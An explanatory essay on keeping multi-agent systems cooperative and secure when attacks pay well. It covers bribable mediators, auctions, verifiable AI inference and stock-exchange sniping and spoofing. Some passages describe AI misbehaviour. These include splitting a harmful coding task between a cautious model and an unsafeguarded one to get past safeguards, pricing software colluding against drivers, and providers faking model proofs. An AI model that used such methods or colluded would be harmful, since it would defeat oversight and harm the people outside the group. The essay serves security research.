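# Security and cooperation of multi-agent systems in markets where attacks pay well

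## What strong incentives to attack do to cooperating systems

A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose results depend on one another's actions. An agent can be a program, firm or person that chooses its actions to pursue its own objective. Stock exchanges, electricity auctions, blockchains and the teams of AI agents that companies now use for shared tasks are all examples. Economists and computer scientists have developed many methods for getting agents to cooperate and for keeping a few bad ones from spoiling the result. These methods rely on assumptions about how participants behave, which are mostly sensible when cheating earns little. But where anyone can join and one successful attack can earn millions of dollars, attackers who learn as they go will target those assumptions.

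An online auction for a used camera has nearly all the parts. The seller and the bidders are agents. The site's rules are the mechanism, which turns what agents submit into an outcome and payments. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, then with bids of $300 and $200, the winner pays $200. The site is also a mediator, since it receives everyone's messages and coordinates the sale. If it holds the buyer's money until the camera arrives, the escrow account is a commitment device, which binds an agent to a future action in a way others can rely on.

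There are several ways to cheat in an auction for a $300 camera, though the gains are small. Two bidders who agree that one of them will stay out are colluding, which means cooperating at the expense of someone outside the group, in this case the seller. A seller who bids $290 from a second account commits a Sybil attack (one party posing as many), and the winner pays $90 more. The seller has to guess how high to bid, but the auction site can see the bids before adding a fake one. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) lists the auctioneer's late fake bid among the ways a mediator can extract money from the people it serves.

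### What "hyper-adversarial" means

"Hyper-adversarial" is not a settled technical term. Phil Daian, in *MEV for AI people*, an undated set of slides, uses it in passing for the behaviour of programs on blockchains that compete for maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit open to whoever controls which transactions go in and in what order. The programme of a May 2023 workshop, *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol* (2023), has Daian recommending cryptocurrencies as an "ultra-adversarial sandbox" for testing theories about agents. Neither document defines the label. Incentives are hyper-adversarial, in the sense that matters for the cases below, when four conditions hold together:

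1. One success earns far more than any penalty the system can impose.
2. Entry is open and identities are cheap, so an attacker whom the operator bans can come back under another name.
3. Attackers observe the system and adapt to its defences.
4. The gains are hard to reverse.

The second condition contributes to the first, because a penalty can only take what the attacker has left within reach, such as a deposit, an account balance or a reputation, and a throwaway account has very little of any of these. On the fourth condition, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) distinguishes reversible harm from harm that can only be contained. An operator may be able to roll back a transaction, but revoking a stolen password only stops further misuse and does not make the secret private again.

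Real markets meet these conditions to different degrees. A stock exchange knows who its members are and can sometimes cancel trades, unlike a blockchain where anyone with an internet connection can submit a transaction.

### What cooperation methods take for granted

A benign setting is one where participants follow the protocol or can gain little by breaking it. Methods built for such settings tend to share five assumptions.

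The first assumption is that mediators are honest. Sun and colleagues find it, often unstated, across much of cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems can solve cooperation problems. For example, some learning algorithms let each agent adjust to the internal parameters of the others. Firms will not want to publish those parameters, so they would probably ask a mediator to vouch for them. An agent could then bribe the mediator to vouch for false ones, at almost no risk, because no single agent can prove the cheating.

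Even an honest mediator can be given false information. The same paper discusses a design in which the mediator collects reports of what each agent observed and earned, then writes the contract that looks best given those reports. If agents misreport, the terms fit what they reported instead of their actual situation.

In many tests, the experimenter also fixes the number of bad participants in advance. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, has asked for work on how well cooperation survives "the injection of a small number of malicious agents".

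Identity is another problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that encryption and access control were developed for participants with stable, well-defined identities, whereas most current deployments let AI agents borrow the credentials of a person or a service. After a few rounds of delegation, it can be impossible to tell which agent did what. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, adds that people can copy, modify and delete agents. It therefore excludes proposals that simply carry over human reputation systems or blockchain identities. A bad reputation does little to deter an operator who can delete the agent and start another.

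The last assumption is that penalties deter. Designers can make an agent's commitment believable by building in a cryptographic proof that the agent did what it promised, or by watching the agent and punishing it if it didn't. Sun and colleagues report that in 2023 such proofs made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower to run, so most deployed systems relied on punishment. They argue that punishment falls short when payoffs have a "fat tail", meaning that rare outcomes are enormous, and cite a $20 million loss caused by the exploitation of lopsided payoffs.

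### When an attack pays

Let G be the gain the attacker keeps, C the cost of the attack, d the chance that a penalty follows and P the size of that penalty. The attack pays when

G > C + dP.

Suppose every seller in a marketplace posts a $100,000 deposit. A certain fraud costs $5,000 to set up, and the operator catches it 30% of the time and confiscates the deposit when it does. The expected cost of the fraud is $5,000 + 0.3 × $100,000 = $35,000, so the deposit deters a seller who would gain only $20,000 from it.

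If the marketplace grows until the same fraud brings in $2 million that nobody can claw back, the attacker's expected profit is $1,965,000. Better detection alone cannot deter this fraud, because an attacker who is certain to be caught loses $105,000 and still keeps the $2 million. At the old detection rate, the deposit would have to exceed ($2,000,000 − $5,000) ÷ 0.3, or $6.65 million, and few honest sellers could post that. Once G is larger than C + P, no value of d is high enough to deter the attack. The operator has to reduce what the attacker can keep, for example by delaying payouts, or make the attack itself more expensive.

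For an attack that works only some of the time, G is the average take per attempt. A 1-in-200 chance of taking $2 million is worth $10,000 per attempt. If a fresh account costs a few hundred dollars and failure carries no other penalty, it makes sense for the attacker to keep trying. The formula leaves out attackers who want to do damage for its own sake, and it assumes that other attackers are indifferent to risk.

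Blockchain researchers use similar inequalities. In *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (2025), the potential traitor is a validator, who locks up a deposit for the right to check transactions. A validator accepts a bribe only if it exceeds the sum of the validator's reward for honest work, the stake it commits to the attack, and the deposit it will forfeit. When several protocols are each backed by their own validators' stake, attacking the whole system costs as much as attacking the cheapest protocol. Pooling all the stake in a single protocol makes bribery more expensive.

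### Counting bad participants and pricing them

Byzantine fault tolerance, an older way of handling bad participants in distributed computing, lets a group of computers agree on a common record even if some of them break down or lie. Leslie Lamport and two colleagues posed the underlying problem in 1982. The standard guarantee holds while fewer than a third of the computers are faulty, so a network of 100 tolerates up to 33.

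In a network of 100 nodes where a decision takes 67 votes, any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members. If 33 nodes are faulty, at least one shared member is honest and will not vote for two conflicting records. With 34 faulty nodes, all the shared members may be faulty, and the network can then approve two contradictory histories, one in which a buyer has paid and another in which the buyer still has the money.

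This treats the number of faulty nodes as fixed, which suits hardware failures, but when attacks are profitable, the number depends on the size of the prize. Suppose a network has 100 nodes and each costs $10,000 to corrupt. Corrupting the 34 needed for an attack costs $340,000, and a $20 million prize is almost 59 times that. To make the attack unprofitable, the network would need about 6,000 nodes at the same price, or 100 nodes that each cost more than $588,000 to corrupt.

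Some newer protocols try to make bribery more expensive. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) studies nodes that raise an alarm, where a single alert is enough, so an attacker must silence all n of them. In its sequential version, the nodes take turns, and bribing the node in position i costs λ(i − 1), where λ is a fixed sum of money. Bribing all of them costs λn(n − 1)/2. For 100 nodes and a λ of $10,000, the total is $49.5 million, compared with $1 million if every node cost a flat $10,000. The paper proves that a rational attacker bribes nobody if the attack pays less than the total bribe. However, raising an alarm is easier than agreeing on a record, and the designer in this example still has to know that no attack will pay more than $49.5 million.

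Other papers study penalties for attacking. *STAKE* (2026) addresses a colluding majority that tries to spend the same money twice, and pays participants who betray the coalition from the attackers' deposits. Bribery weakens this deterrent because malicious players become better able to recruit self-interested ones as their own share rises. The same paper describes another protocol, CoBRA, which keeps the forfeited deposit at or above the attack's profit. That is the right target if the protocol can measure the whole profit. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) also models the exchange rate of the blockchain's token during an attack, which matters because a deposit held in the token loses value if the attack makes the price crash. Its model caps the attacker's budget for bribes, but that cap may not hold if the prize is large enough.

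AI agents often negotiate in free text, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that such channels fall outside the threat models of Byzantine fault tolerance. Security engineers usually assume the worst case, in which one adversary controls all the compromised machines. With AI agents, the attacking coalition may also grow during the attack, as its members attack other agents or induce them to join.

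The authors argue more broadly that security in these systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Their clearest evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get two language models to produce vulnerable code. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters gave the hard subtasks to the capable, cautious model and the objectionable ones to a weaker model without safeguards, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. The authors therefore propose research on designing environments and protocols, tracing where content and actions came from, and monitoring, containing and attributing attacks. They also warn that defences can make systems less useful or work against each other. They call their stance anticipatory because many of the threats they describe are not yet common among AI agents,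 although some have existed in markets for years.

### Three ways for agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions. The report's simulations paired a model trained on American driving rules with one trained on Indian rules. The two sets of rules tell drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

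Conflict means any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that leaves some of them worse off than necessary without benefiting the others. An AI assistant can cause conflict without fighting anyone, for example by booking a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group don't want. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors. The researchers who found this took it as strong evidence that the software had learned to keep prices up, at drivers' expense.

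The report predicts that miscoordination will fade as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems become more capable, because in both cases the agents' objectives differ from what others want. Attacks that satisfy G > C + dP belong with these two, and a more capable attacker will find more such attacks. The report names seven risk factors behind the failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

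### The case for testing with real money

Sun and colleagues argued in 2023 that nobody knew whether the techniques of cooperative AI would work under real incentives. They urged researchers to run existing cooperation methods on blockchains and let strangers attack them, since programs there already made binding commitments to one another with millions to billions of dollars at stake.

The paper argues from examples and reports no experiment of its own. Several of its authors worked for Flashbots, the Ethereum Foundation or a crypto investment firm, so they were recommending their own field as the laboratory. A method that fails on a blockchain might also work well where courts can recover stolen money. Still, in tests without real incentives, the attackers may not keep attacking. *System level safety evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which researchers told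 some language-model agents to sabotage a simulated institution. The saboteurs drifted back towards cooperating, and the institution broke down only when a very high proportion of the agents were adversaries. The researchers attributed this apparent robustness to the difficulty of getting the models to keep attacking, whereas an attacker who stood to gain $20 million would be unlikely to stop.

Funders have since taken up part of the idea. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) supports work on the safety of interacting agents, and Schmidt Sciences' description of the programme lists realistic testbeds first and rules out toy systems. *Scaling Trust* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, argues that security tools are unlikely to be secure unless people test them in live, adversarial environments.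 ARIA plans an Arena open to entrants worldwide, with prize funds of several million pounds and red teams whose sole goal is to make other agents break their security policies. This would reproduce open entry and adaptive attackers fairly well. The payoff from a real attack is harder to reproduce, because the organiser sets the prize in advance and a red team cannot win more than that.

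## A traffic signal that can be bribed: cooperation through a mediator

Sun and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on a mediator to be honest with a small game adapted from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Two cars approach a crossing, and each driver can choose Fast, Caution or Stop. A traffic signal acts as the mediator, drawing a pair of moves at random and recommending one to each driver. In the payoff table, the row driver's payoff comes first.

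| | Column: Fast | Column: Caution | Column: Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: Fast | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 7, 2 |
| Row: Caution | 1, 3 | 2.1, 2.1 | 6, 2 |
| Row: Stop | 2, 7 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |

The signal FS recommends Fast to Row and Stop to Column. The mediator sends FS and SF with probability 1/3 each, and SC and CS with probability 1/6 each. The paper sometimes reverses the letters, which swaps the drivers in its examples. With Row's letter always first, an obedient Row earns 7 on FS, 2 on SF, 2 on SC and 6 on CS, for an average of

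7/3 + 2/3 + 2/6 + 6/6 = 4.33.

Column earns the same, because the game is symmetric.

This arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which means that no player can earn more on average by ignoring the signal and always making the same move, as long as the others obey. If π(s) is the probability of signal s and u is the player's payoff, the condition is that for every fixed move a,

Σ π(s) u(obey, s) ≥ Σ π(s) u(a, s).

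A Row player who always goes Fast earns 7 on FS, 0 on SF, 3 on SC and 7 on CS, or 4.00 on average. Always choosing Caution earns 3.68 and always stopping earns 3.00, so obeying the signal is best.

Researchers like coarse correlated equilibria because simple learning algorithms find them. An agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed move would have earned over the same rounds. When all agents use algorithms that keep regret small, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the definition only compares following the signal with choosing a fixed move in advance, so it doesn't cover a driver who looks at the signal first and then decides whether to follow it.

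### Disobeying the signal and buying it

Row sees Caution only when the signal is CS, so Row then knows that Column will stop and can earn 7 instead of 6 by going Fast. An algorithm that minimises "swap regret" would learn to go Fast here, because it checks separately for each move whether another would have done better on the same occasions.

This disobedience does no harm by itself, since Column earns 2 either way. The danger comes when both drivers can see the whole signal, as the paper assumes. On CS, Column can then expect Row to drive cautiously and can earn 3 instead of 2 by going Fast. If both drivers give in to temptation, each gets 0.

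Row can also pay the mediator to send FS every time. Row then earns 7 per draw instead of an average of 4.33, so it gains from any bribe below 2.67 per draw. Sun and colleagues put the mediator's possible profit at about 2 per draw. Column's average falls from 4.33 to 2. Both drivers still obey the signal, and an honest mediator also sends FS a third of the time, so nobody can detect the bribe from a single draw.

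Ten FS signals in a row would be suspicious, because an honest mediator produces such a run about once in 59,000 tries. But the mediator could cheat more sparingly, for example by turning one SF in ten into FS. Each switch raises Row's payoff by 5 and lowers Column's by 5. The expected excess of FS signals would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for suspicion, after about 800 draws. By then Row would have gained about 133 from the switches.

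The paper deters disobedience with a credible commitment to destroy more than 1 of a driver's payoff if the driver departs from the recommended move. If each driver locks up a deposit of 1.5, then on CS, going Fast earns Row 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, less than the 6 from obeying. Column's payoff from disobeying falls from 3 to 1.5, less than the 2 from stopping. This is the attack condition with certain detection, a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1.5.

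The deposit does nothing to prevent bribery, because nobody disobeys a bribed signal. It also makes things slightly worse for the victim, since a Column who suspects the mediator and refuses to stop will lose the deposit as well as collide with Row. The mediator could post a deposit too, but someone would have to prove the bribe before confiscating it.

A better remedy is to have the drivers make the random draw instead of the mediator. Each driver can seal a random number, and once both have opened their numbers, the sum determines the signal. Neither driver can control the result alone. The second to open might refuse after seeing that the sum is unfavourable, but everyone can see who refused, so a large enough deposit deters this.

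### What each method needs someone to prove

Several well-known methods for getting AI agents to cooperate rely on a party that could be bribed. In centralised training with decentralised execution, a coordinator trains the agents together, using information from all of them, and then each agent acts on its own. Agents that later meet strangers need proof of how those strangers were trained. Sun and colleagues point out that whoever supplies the proof can largely decide which equilibrium the agents reach. In the traffic game, (Fast, Stop) and (Stop, Fast) are both equilibria. A car maker could pay the coordinator to train its cars to go Fast and everyone else's to Stop, and to certify that the training was neutral.

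Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the algorithms that adjust to other agents' internal parameters. A LOLA agent predicts how its moves will change what its opponent learns next, and chooses moves that steer this learning to its own advantage. If it relies on parameters the opponent reports, it needs proof that the opponent really runs them. Otherwise a driver could gain by reporting the parameters of a car that never stops, because a LOLA agent that believed the report would learn to stop. The agent can instead estimate its opponent's strategy from observed behaviour, which requires no proof but usually worsens the agent's performance.

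Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) had agents learn to write contracts that attach payments to actions. Both sides need assurance that payments will be made and that the record of who did what is accurate. Anyone who can falsify the record can get paid for work they didn't do. A contract can also be unfair even if everyone honours it. Sun and colleagues report that one agent can learn to propose terms that give it nearly all the benefit of cooperating. If working together is worth an extra $100, the proposer may keep $99.99. They expect deployed agents to fight over the right to propose, for example by flooding the network so that the mediator never receives a rival's offer.

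In mediated reinforcement learning, which Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev described in 2023, a mediator writes a contract from the agents' reports. The mediator is itself a learning agent that can make binding commitments. Agents need to prove their reports, because an agent that overstates its losses can get better terms. The participants also need to know that the mediator is learning to serve the whole group, because a mediator that earned fees from a single participant could learn to favour that participant even if every report were true.

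In Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium (2004), players can cooperate without a mediator. Each player submits a program that can read the other's, and a simple version cooperates if the two are identical. Two cars could agree in this way to play Caution and Stop on CS. They would need proof that each car runs the code it displays and that both receive the same inputs. An owner who modifies a car to misread CS as FS gains 1 each time, possibly without changing the program.

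Identical programs can also be a liability in some games. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a program that tries to match its opponent is easy to exploit. Players therefore must agree on which game they are playing before they can rely on each other's code.

### Lying to one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter a few numbers into a learning agent and then let the agents play each other many times. Each agent keeps its regret small, as measured by the numbers it received. A user can gain by entering false numbers, because the other agents react to what the user's agent does.

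In one example, two firms sell the same product and their agents decide how much to make. With amounts rescaled to whole dollars, the price is $120 minus $1 for each unit the two firms make, and each unit costs $60 to produce. The table compares three pairs of declared costs.

| Cost declared to the agent | Units made (A, B) | Price | True profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $60, B: $60 | 20, 20 | $80 | $400, $400 |
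| A: $45, B: $60 | 30, 15 | $75 | $450, $225 |
| A: $48, B: $48 | 24, 24 | $72 | $288, $288 |

When firm A understates its cost, its agent produces more than it would if it had the true cost. Firm B's agent responds to the lower price by cutting production, which more than makes up for what A loses by overproducing. But B can also understate its cost. If both firms choose their best lie, each declares a cost of $48 and earns less than if both had told the truth. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

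No agent in this example breaks a rule, and there is no mediator to bribe. An auditor inspecting the software would find each agent running its published algorithm correctly on a false number. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant strategy, a move that is best whatever the others do, can also gain by misreporting. It gains if it would earn more by moving first and letting the others respond, provided that the agent accepts a wide enough range of numbers. In one of their examples, though, misreporting leaves both users better off.

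In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and no bidder can gain by misstating their value to the auctioneer. But the companion paper, *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), shows that users of learning agents can gain by exaggerating their values to their own agents. In its simulation, one user values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. After a short initial phase, the high-value user's agent always wins and pays about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 it would pay if both agents bid truthfully. The losing agent earns nothing whether it bids 0.1 or 0.5, so it never learns to bid its full value. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid and bidders ordinarily have a reason to bid below their values, users do best to tell their agents the truth.

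*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proposes a fix in which the auctioneer usually runs a second-price auction but occasionally substitutes a randomised truthful auction, where the size of a losing agent's bid also matters. The agents then learn to bid the values they were given, and the most a user can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The fix still depends on the auctioneer following the rules.

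### Auctioneers who invent bids

Suppose two people bid $100 and $70 in a sealed second-price auction. The winner should pay $70. The auctioneer reads both bids, reports a second-highest bid of $99, and collects an extra $29. The winner cannot object, because someone might really have bid $99, and the loser learns only that their bid was too low. The auctioneer could get the same result with a late fake bid of $99, known as a shill bid. A block builder can exploit similar advance knowledge, because it sees blockchain transactions before choosing their order.

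*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls such a deviation safe, because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer prefers following the rules to any safe deviation. The paper cites an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging an elderly mail bidder his full bid on every lot. Some online advertising auctioneers have raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids. Buyers and publishers could have caught them by comparing data, but neither side had the full record.

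Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can be static, strategy-proof and credible at once. Static means that each bidder acts once without seeing the others' bids, and strategy-proof means that bidders have no reason to misstate their values. The proof assumes that bidders have independent private values drawn from the same distribution, that only winners pay, and that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. If everyone announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer would have nothing to misrepresent.

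A revenue-maximising seller who wants two of the properties has exactly one standard format for each pair:

- The second-price auction is static and strategy-proof, but the auctioneer can inflate the price.
- The first-price auction is static and credible. The winner pays their own bid, so a fake second bid changes nothing, but bidders have to guess how far below their values to bid.
- The ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible, but it takes many rounds.

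The ascending auction is credible because a fake bid risks driving away the last real bidder. Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and only one bidder remains at $70. The auctioneer can sell now for $70 or invent a bid to push the price to $80. The remaining bidder's value lies between $70 and $100, so they accept $80 with probability 2/3. The fake bid therefore brings in $53.33 on average, so an auctioneer who wants revenue will take the $70.

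This works because the auctioneer doesn't know how high each bidder will go, which may no longer be true when the bidders are software. Sun and colleagues note that some mediators can simulate the agents they serve as often as they like. An auctioneer with a copy of a bidding program could run it, learn that it quits at $100, and push the price to $99. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) calls an auction weakly shill-proof if the seller does not profit from fake bids on average, and strongly shill-proof if even a seller who knows every bidder's value does not profit from them. Among revenue-maximising auctions, every strongly shill-proof auction is credible, but a credible auction is only guaranteed to be weakly shill-proof.

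*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller's own cost is private. Such a seller can still use an ascending auction.

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) describes an auction in which bidders first submit sealed bids that nobody can read or change, then open them in a second round. The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid after reading the real ones. A dishonest auctioneer could still submit several fake bids in the first round and open only the useful ones, so bidders who fail to open their bids forfeit a deposit.

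The guarantee holds when very high values are rare enough. With a heavy-tailed distribution, forfeiting a few deposits may be worth the chance to charge more to a bidder with an exceptionally high value. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that the method originally needed a blockchain, but later work made it possible to use any public broadcast channel instead. Researchers have also extended the method to auctions with several winners, but only when the rules about who can win together form a mathematical structure called a matroid.

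### What it costs to prove which model ran

Many of these methods would be safer if an agent could prove that it runs the model it claims to run. The usual tool is a zero-knowledge proof. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can then check, without seeing the weights, that this model produced the answer from a given prompt.

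The 10 to 20 times overhead that Sun and colleagues quoted in 2023 was for small networks on ordinary processors. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares newer systems and measures several of them. In its tests, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. The proof has to account for every intermediate value in a form of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for.

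The fastest system with published code is FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary operation, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The table gives proving speeds for several systems. Their models, hardware and security levels differ, so the table shows the range of speeds but does not rank the methods.

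| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics processor | 0.39 s | Xia and colleagues |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Server processor | 0.68 s | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Server processors | 0.69–0.94 s | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 graphics processor | 0.019 s | Xia and colleagues |
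| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 graphics processor | 0.009 s | Help Net Security |

Attestable's figure comes from its own early benchmarks, which outsiders could not re-run as of August 2026, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the same Llama model that FlashProve uses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's paper.

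At FlashProve's overhead, proving a reply that took one cent of GPU time to generate costs about 72 to 94 cents. That is trivial for an agent committing $20 million but far too expensive for one sending thousands of routine messages. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, which is fast enough for an audit or a deposit dispute but too slow for a counterparty who has to answer within milliseconds.

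According to Infobae, FlashProve also supports at most 1,024 tokens of context and requires the model to use integer arithmetic and choose its words without randomness. Most providers run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's preferred word at every position. A provider that wants to prove its replies exactly therefore has to serve the integer version.

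Centralised training would require proving how a model was trained, which takes even more computation. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times for one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, even though that step changed only a small add-on to the model.

Checks that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider seal a record of the whole computation and then open a few randomly chosen parts. For Llama-2-7B, sealing the record took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. A cheating provider may escape any one check, so the method suits repeated use with penalties for those who get caught. It becomes less reliable when a single false answer is worth more than the penalty.

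*VET Your Agent* (2025) considers two other options for autonomous agents, including a trading bot. Secure hardware can run large models, but users have to trust its manufacturer. A committee can repeat the computation and vote on the result, but most of its members have to be honest. The paper concludes that neither these methods nor cryptographic proofs are enough for today's agents that use a language model through a company's online service.

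Even a valid full proof can mislead. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's structure but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof still verifies because the provider did run the weights it had fingerprinted. A proof of execution also doesn't establish that the input was true. A car can provably run its published program and still go Fast on CS if its owner has altered the camera to read CS as FS.

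## Stock exchanges: speed races, fake orders and the crash of May 2010

Stock and futures exchanges are mediators with published rules, known members and regulators who can demand their records. Even when an exchange follows its rules exactly, some traders can profit at the expense of others by reacting a few millionths of a second sooner or by posting orders they never intend to carry out.

Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A limit order gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, for example "buy 100 shares at $99.95 or less". If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in the book, where other traders can see its price and size. The highest waiting offer to buy is the bid, and the lowest waiting offer to sell is the ask. The exchange matches each new order with the best-priced order on the other side. Among orders at the same price, the one that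 arrived first trades first, a rule called time priority.

A market maker is a firm that keeps orders waiting both to buy and to sell. With a bid of $99.95 and an ask of $100.05, it earns the 10-cent difference, called the spread, each time one customer sells it a share and another buys one. In return, investors can trade immediately instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. The market maker's main risk is that the share's value changes before it can update its orders.

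This design works well if tiny differences in arrival time are harmless and traders intend to carry out the orders they post. Both assumptions were reasonable on a trading floor, where people shouted their orders and nobody could exploit a lead of a thousandth of a second.

### Racing to hit an outdated price

When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, the asks posted on other exchanges for funds that track the same index become too low. The market makers who posted them rush to cancel, while other firms rush to buy at the old price. Traders call such purchases sniping, or latency arbitrage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that someone profits even though everyone is acting on the same public news, because exchanges process messages one at a time.

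If one of N equally fast firms has posted the outdated quote, it sends a cancellation when the news arrives, and the other N − 1 firms each send an order to trade. The exchange is equally likely to handle any of these messages first, so the quoting firm loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N.

With four firms, that probability is 3/4. If the quote is for 100 shares and the price is wrong by 10 cents, $10 is at stake. The quoting firm loses $7.50 on average, and each of the three snipers gains $2.50.

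The quoting firm has to recover its losses of $7.50 per race from its other customers. It will keep quoting only if it also makes the $2.50 per race it could earn by sniping instead, so the spread has to bring in $10 per race. If ordinary investors trade 1,000 shares against its quotes between races, each share has to bring in an extra cent. The ask therefore rises by a cent and the bid falls by a cent, which widens the spread by two cents. A firm too slow to race needs the same spread, because it loses the full $10 every time.

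If all four firms double their speed, the quoting firm still loses three races in four. But if only one firm gets faster, it will win every race, so each has a reason to keep spending. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware and space on the rooftops of exchanges. None of this breaks a rule, so the expected penalty in the attack condition is zero.

Ordinary market data can't show how common the races are, because a firm that arrives too late leaves no trace in the order book. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the messages between firms and the exchange, including the exchange's notices to firms that they were too late. Britain's financial regulator, where O'Neill worked, had requested the messages from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest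 listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same stock at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The time allowed between messages depended on how quickly the exchange responded, up to a maximum of 500 microseconds (millionths of a second).

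| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per stock in the FTSE 100 (the 100 largest companies) | 537 a day, about one a minute |
| Most common lead of the winner over the first loser | 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Share of races that the top six firms won | 82% |
| Estimated annual value in stock markets worldwide | About $5 billion (range $2.3–8.4 billion) |

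A day's races in the average FTSE 100 stock lasted 0.043 seconds in total. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's, but the exchange's systems processed it first.

Race profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of trading outside races, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. The average spread was just over 3 basis points, so the researchers estimate that eliminating the races would reduce this trading cost by 17%. They think ordinary savers need not worry about the cost of the races, though it matters to large investors.

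In the data, unlike in the four-firm example, many of the losers were slower firms that never had a realistic chance of cancelling their quotes. Only about one race message in nine was an attempt to cancel. The top six firms did about 80% of the buying and selling against outdated quotes but had posted only 42% of those quotes.

Failed attempts also cost little. The exchange charged a penny for an order that either traded at once or expired. The average prize was £2, so trying paid off if a firm succeeded more than once in 200 tries, leaving aside trading fees and the fixed cost of being fast. Firms could have improved their odds by sending the same order from several accounts through different entry points, a small Sybil attack. The researchers found no sign of this and guess that the exchange would have spotted it easily.

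The $5 billion figure is less certain than the London measurements because it assumes that the relationship between race profits, trading volume and volatility in London in 2015 holds elsewhere. It also covers only shares and leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options, where firms also race.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

Spoofing exploits the assumption that orders are sincere. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American law that banned it in 2010, defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe a related trick called layering, in which a trader submits a relatively large number of orders on one side of the order book to move the price.

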